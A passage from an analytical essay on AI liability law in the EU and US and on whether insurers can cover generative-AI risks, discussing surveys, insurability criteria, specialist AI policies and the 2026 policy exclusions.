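The other proposal became law as the revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to AgentInsured (2026). It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

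A claimant under the new directive must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for software updates within their control, and no contract can remove their liability to an injured person. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

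These rules would help the cyclist but not the supplier whose orders disappeared. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify for compensation under these rules by themselves. Many of the harms that businesses fear from generative AI therefore remain under the member states' own laws, which often require victims to prove fault. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, De Boiscuille describes the result as an updated version of the old regime that still has limited ability to ensure compensation.

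### Which rules make AI easier to insure

Li and Faure (2025), in *The insurability of AI-related risks*, an article in the Association's journal, find that the EU's new rules can both help and hinder insurers. Legal definitions of AI, explicit duties for companies, and presumptions about defects and causes can make it clearer when a policyholder will have to pay. Explicit duties can also reduce adverse selection and moral hazard. An insurer could ask for the risk-management records that the AI Act requires and make compliance a condition of cover. But they also argue that the new rules can make risks less foreseeable by adding legal and causal uncertainty and creating new problems of adverse selection and moral hazard.

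A presumption of causation can raise an insurer's costs or make them harder to predict. In an invented example, 100 people a year each claim €100,000 from companies that one insurer covers. If they have to prove that AI caused their harm, 20 succeed and the insurer pays €2 million. If courts presume causation, 70 succeed and it pays €7 million, but the insurer can charge for the increase. A vague rule is harder to insure. If the cost could be anywhere between €2 million and €7 million, depending on the judges, the insurer must charge for the worst outcome or offer less cover.

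Insurance Europe raised both kinds of objection to the AI Liability Directive. It said the threshold for disclosing evidence was too vague and that it was unclear how courts should assess whether a causal link was likely. It also said the presumption would place a heavy burden on defendants and encourage litigation. It wanted the directive to cover only actual failures of high-risk systems. The complaints about vagueness fit Li and Faure's argument well. The complaint about the burden on defendants is mainly about cost, and a higher cost doesn't make a risk uninsurable if buyers can still afford the premium.

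Insurance Europe also argued that the Commission should withdraw the proposal if it added nothing to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. But the proposal could have helped victims with claims that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination claims. Its withdrawal removed one source of uncertainty but left insurers with 27 national systems of fault-based law.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that generous liability rules can hurt the people they are supposed to protect, because much liability insurance duplicates cover that victims already have. People with health insurance pay twice for protection against the same medical bill when they also pay higher prices to fund companies' liability cover. Strict liability for businesses would greatly increase this duplication, so it could leave people worse off even if it made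 AI somewhat safer. The argument is weaker where health insurers can reclaim their payments from the liable company, and for harms that people seldom insure against, such as damage to their reputation.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing liability policies already cover some of that liability without mentioning AI.

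### Compulsory insurance and a single liable party

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, support compulsory insurance only where an activity may cause serious damage and the resulting claims could make the operator insolvent.

The risk of insolvency can weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company has assets of €200,000 and runs an AI system with a 2% chance each year of causing €5 million of harm. A safeguard costing €10,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing €50,000 of expected harm a year. But the company's own expected loss would fall by only 1% of €200,000, or €2,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If it had to insure against the full €5 million,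 and the insurer lowered the annual premium by €50,000 for companies with the safeguard, buying it would make financial sense.

This works only if the insurer can tell who has the safeguard. Insurance Europe warns that compulsory cover could instead increase moral hazard. It argues that mandatory insurance needs similar risks, enough data, competition between insurers and sufficient reinsurance, and that AI is too varied to meet these conditions. Authorities also use vehicle registers to enforce motor insurance, and there is no such register of AI operators. These are strong objections to a general duty to insure AI, but they have less force for self-driving cars, which already have both registers and compulsory insurance.

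Insurance Europe's members would gain customers from a mandate, so they are not opposing it simply to protect their sales. But it might also require them to cover risks they would rather refuse, or to charge prices they consider too low.

Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, goes much further than Faure and Li. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, he finds the current EU rules inadequate and recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Victims would then know whom to sue, as they do under the British rule for self-driving cars, and insurers would know who needs cover, which answers part of Krieg's worry about agents. It would still be difficult to decide which systems are high-risk. The retailer's agent probably wouldn't qualify under the AI Act's categories,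 so the supplier would be no better off. The operator would also need a realistic way to recover money from the developer, and suppliers' waivers could prevent that.

### Proposals in the United States

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. It would also forbid developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit their own liability, which would undermine many of the waivers Jia and colleagues describe.

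The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. The first bill would make it easier for the patient with the misread scan to sue the developer, whose product liability insurer could then have to pay the claim. The RISE Act would leave more of the cost with the doctor's malpractice insurer.

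## Whether losses from generative AI can be insured

Even when insurers know who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, they must decide whether to cover the losses. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia and colleagues asked firms whether they wanted insurance against losses from generative AI, then used Berliner's nine criteria to judge whether insurers could provide it. They found strong demand but serious obstacles to supply, and expected cover to widen gradually as insurers learn.

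### What businesses want

The online survey ran in February 2025 and had 22 questions. It covered 600 people who make or influence their organisation's insurance decisions, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents needed a basic understanding of generative AI, and their organisations had to be using it already and to have bought or renewed insurance in the past three years.

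More than 90% of respondents saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. More than half wanted to insure against cybersecurity risks, the most common choice, followed by liability to customers and suppliers and then disruption to their own operations. Demand was strongest in the United States and China and in the technology sector. Over 70% of firms with more than 50 employees would pay at least 10% more, compared with under 40% of the smallest firms.

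These results can't show how many businesses in general want AI cover, because every business in the sample already used generative AI and bought insurance. The Geneva Association obscures this in its press release by stating that 71% of the surveyed businesses had adopted generative AI in at least one function. That figure can't describe the sample, which excluded firms that didn't use generative AI. In the report, it comes from a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

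Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution, though they still consider it a strong sign that firms would pay more. Their caution is justified because the question asked for a percentage of the organisation's current insurance costs without specifying a coverage limit or exclusions. For a firm that spends $500,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $50,000, and few managers would commit that much without seeing the policy. Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, reports that Neil Kessler, head of the American insurance distributor CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the risk but expects harder conversations about potential losses and insurance budgets.

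Firms that used generative AI most often, or had experienced severe failures with it, wanted insurance more than others. Frequent minor failures did not raise demand. Jia and colleagues see possible adverse selection, because a firm that has had a severe failure may have weak controls that an insurer can't observe.

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 firms have weak controls and expect to lose $50,000 a year each, while the other 80 expect to lose $10,000 each. The average expected loss is $18,000. If an insurer charges that amount, and all of the riskier firms but only half of the safer ones buy cover, average claims are about $23,300 and the insurer loses more than $5,000 on each policy.

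The survey is weaker evidence of adverse selection than Ning's study of cyber insurance, which used actual contracts. A firm that suffered a severe failure may also have fixed the cause and now just be more aware of the danger. Insurers can reduce adverse selection by asking about past failures and charging more to firms that have had them.

### Scoring generative AI against the nine criteria

Jia and colleagues see the biggest problems with three actuarial criteria: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They also see difficulties with the others.

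| Criterion | Main difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Hard to judge if nobody has tested the system systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty code could cause massive outages, and errors may persist for a long time |
| Average loss | Misinformation and regulatory fines could be costly |
| Loss frequency | Little data and very varied uses, though losses should become frequent enough in the medium term |
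| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check customers' AI and how they manage it |
| Premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which smaller firms may be unable to afford |
| Coverage limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Policymakers may object to insurance for harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues support the scores for maximum and average loss with scenarios, such as a faulty diagnostic system that harms many patients. Scenarios are a reasonable way to judge how large a loss could be, but a poor guide to the average because people tend to imagine severe cases. The average also includes small losses, such as the roughly C$800 that a chatbot's error cost Air Canada.

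Tomo Asaka of Tokio Marine writes in a contribution to the report that insurers can often assess cyber risk from public data, but AI risks are mostly internal to companies, so insurers know less about them than their clients do. Certification is still immature, and a model may change after the insurer has examined it. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers require audits, certificates and incident reports as conditions of cover.

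Besides being subjective, the scoring treats generative AI as a single risk, which hides large differences between threats. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condensed Berliner's list to six criteria and applied them to individual threats. Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and model drift (loss of accuracy when real-world data differ from a model's training data) met all six. The failure of a foundation model, a general model that many firms build on, did not meet three of the criteria: losses would not be independent, their size would have no clear limit, and cover would not be affordable.

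This suggests that maximum loss is a problem mainly because many firms depend on the same models. Leung and colleagues' verdict on hallucinations is probably too favourable. They count the prices that several insurers already quote as evidence that pricing is feasible, but an insurer can quote a price for a risk it understands poorly.

Eling had already applied Berliner's criteria to AI in the Association's journal. Eling, Nuessle and Staubli (2021), in *The impact of artificial intelligence along the insurance value chain*, reviewed 91 papers and 22 industry studies. They expected AI to help insurers predict losses, which would reduce information asymmetry. They also thought it could replace frequent small losses with rare large ones. For example, self-driving cars might prevent most ordinary crashes but share the same software errors.

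According to both assessments, AI can make the largest losses worse. They differ on information asymmetry because the 2021 article concerns insurers' use of AI and the 2025 report concerns their customers' use. Jia and colleagues also hope that insurers' own AI tools will help. Their example is the insurer Achmea, which uses a tool to assess storm damage to greenhouses from aerial images and give experts a prioritised list within 48 hours. The tool is useful for assessing damage after a storm, but not for judging whether a customer's chatbot is safe.

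### What firms think they already have

More than 60% of the medium and large firms surveyed believed their current insurance covered generative AI risks. A table in the report, adapted from the broker Aon, compares 14 AI-related perils with eight types of business insurance and marks cover as available, limited or excluded unless the customer arranges an extension. Jia and colleagues conclude that cover has material gaps and that many cyber and professional liability policies are starting to exclude generative AI.

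The firms may be right, since the question was whether any of their policies covered risks related to generative AI. A firm could correctly answer yes because its cyber policy covers attacks by criminals who use AI, and still have no cover if its own AI infringes a patent. Others may be relying on silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that such wording could lead to disputed claims.

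Even insurance that explicitly covers AI risks can be narrow. AXA XL sells an extension to its cyber policies that covers contaminated training data, negligent failure to obtain rights to data, and violations of the EU's AI Act. The extension applies mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models, so it may not cover a firm whose employees use ChatGPT.

Jia and colleagues measure demand by firms' willingness to pay and by their belief that they already have cover. The second measure is odd, since a firm that thinks it has cover has less reason to buy more. If firms are wrong about their cover, some will find out only when an insurer rejects a claim.

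### How AI insurance works

Munich Re has offered its aiSure cover since 2018. Under this cover, an AI company guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the company owes them if the model falls short. Experts examine the model beforehand, and the model's error rate determines the price. Munich Re also offers firms cover for their own losses from AI failures. This cover pays without anyone having to make a legal claim.

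Suppose a company sells software that inspects car parts, and the company guarantees that the software will miss no more than 2% of defects in a year. For every tenth of a percentage point above that, the company owes its customer $20,000, up to $1 million. If the software misses 3.5%, the company owes $300,000 and claims it from its insurer. If the estimated chance of a shortfall, based on tests, is 5% and the average payout is $300,000, the expected cost is $15,000 a year. The insurer adds its running costs and a margin to set the premium.

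This avoids several of the problems in the table of criteria. The insurer can measure the risk before selling the policy, the contract caps the loss, and nobody has to prove negligence. But it works best for tasks with a right answer, because an error rate is much harder to define for a system that writes advertisements or gives advice.

Armilla's liability policy covers a wider range of harm. Armilla writes policies on behalf of insurers, including Chaucer and Axis Capital, and launched this one in April 2025. It covers legal costs and damages when AI underperforms, including through errors and hallucinations, as well as regulatory violations. If a bank's chatbot gives bad advice and a customer sues, the policy could pay the bank's lawyers and any damages up to the limit. The cost depends on the courts and on which answers are wrong, so a chatbot that is wrong once in 1,000 answers might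 cost the bank nothing or a great deal.

Other insurers narrow the risk or inspect it more closely. The Chinese insurer PICC is piloting a policy for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or portrait rights or damages someone's reputation. The policy covers only formal claims that victims first file during the policy period, which protects PICC from claims that arrive decades later. AIUC, a start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover tied to an audit under its AIUC-1 standard. An audit can reduce information asymmetry, but AIUC has a commercial interest in both the standard and the insurance.

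Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that insurers should look at what an AI agent has permission to do. The same model may pose little risk when it drafts text for an employee and much more when it can make payments. He expects several types of policy, rather than a single AI policy, to cover these risks.

### The Association's recommendations

Jia and colleagues urge insurers to start now with pilot policies and modular extensions to existing ones, without waiting for perfect data. Insurers can use simulations where they lack data on past losses, and adjust their terms as they learn. They should require safeguards such as human oversight, bias checks and contingency plans, and could monitor customers' systems continuously or offer risk audits. Jia and colleagues also call for common standards and shared incident data, developed with AI companies, customers and regulators. They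 warn firms not to rely on insurance alone, because this could discourage firms from testing and securing their systems.

Starting with a small pilot is sensible, and cyber insurance began the same way. But what insurers learn may soon be out of date, because AI companies replace their models within months, and claims involving one model may be a poor guide to claims involving the next. A pilot also reveals little about accumulation risk, since an insurer could make money for years before a widely used model fails for many customers at once. The report does not propose a public backstop like the one Pain advocated for cyber risk.

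### Exclusions and new cover in 2026

The expectation that cover would widen was first tested in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This is the basic policy that covers a business if it injures people or damages their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the exclusions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising out of generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third excludes injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

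Verisk defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition would cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors from lawsuits. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, and even over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

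State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions once they are approved, and in July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, insurers might refuse some customers. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risk instead.

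Meanwhile, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March. Armilla and AIUC advertise limits well above the $5 million that many insurers would offer on a single cyber policy in 2023. Judging by these advertised limits, low limits have been less of an obstacle than the Association feared.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found a position on 461 of the possible combinations. The threat was covered in 52.7% of these and excluded in 19.7%, while the insurer was silent in 27.5%. These shares don't measure how much risk insurers have taken on. More than half of the 26 items were AI products, and the researchers call their figure for cover an upper bound because they relied partly on marketing material.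 One Verisk exclusion could also affect far more businesses than a specialist policy with few buyers.

Industry leaders disagree about how far exclusions should go. In October 2026 Evan Greenberg, head of the insurer Chubb, said he could imagine a combination of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI liability cover (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He also said insurers had not considered AI liability in their casualty underwriting, which implies that they have not charged for any silent cover they provide.

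John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer added that where AI changes an existing risk, it cannot be separated from the other causes of a loss. Suppose an employee uses AI to draft a maintenance schedule that omits a lift, and the lift later injures a visitor. An insurer with a broad exclusion might refuse to pay for what looks like an ordinary accident. Studer's objection is a good one, even though each company's view suits its business, since Marsh's clients want broad policies and Chubb would earn premiums from separate ones.

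Insurers seem to be acting more on expected losses than on claims they have paid. Doyle described claims so far as very limited. AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal, but many may never lead to an insurance claim.

The Association was partly right. Specialist cover is widening, but some insurers are preparing to remove AI from general policies, so firms may have to pay extra for protection those policies used to include. Something similar happened in cyber insurance after NotPetya, and that market kept growing. Whether firms can buy back the cover they lose will depend on prices and policy wording that insurers rarely publish.

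Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses across many insurers' clients when a widely used model fails. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many companies at once.

Allen proposes a staged federal backstop for the United States, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, nuclear plant operators buy private insurance, share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, and have their total liability capped. He also wants the standards agency NIST to run a database of AI incidents, licensed independent verifiers to check AI systems against auditable standards, and state insurance commissioners to convene a working group with federal officials.

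The database and the verifiers would supply much of the information that the Association wants insurers to gather. Of the four measures, only the backstop would help pay for a catastrophe, but like a cyber backstop, it might lead companies to take less care. A cap on liability would also leave victims or taxpayers with the losses above it. Nuclear plants are few and easy to identify, unlike the businesses that use AI, so a scheme of this kind would be easier to run for the handful of companies that develop the largest models.
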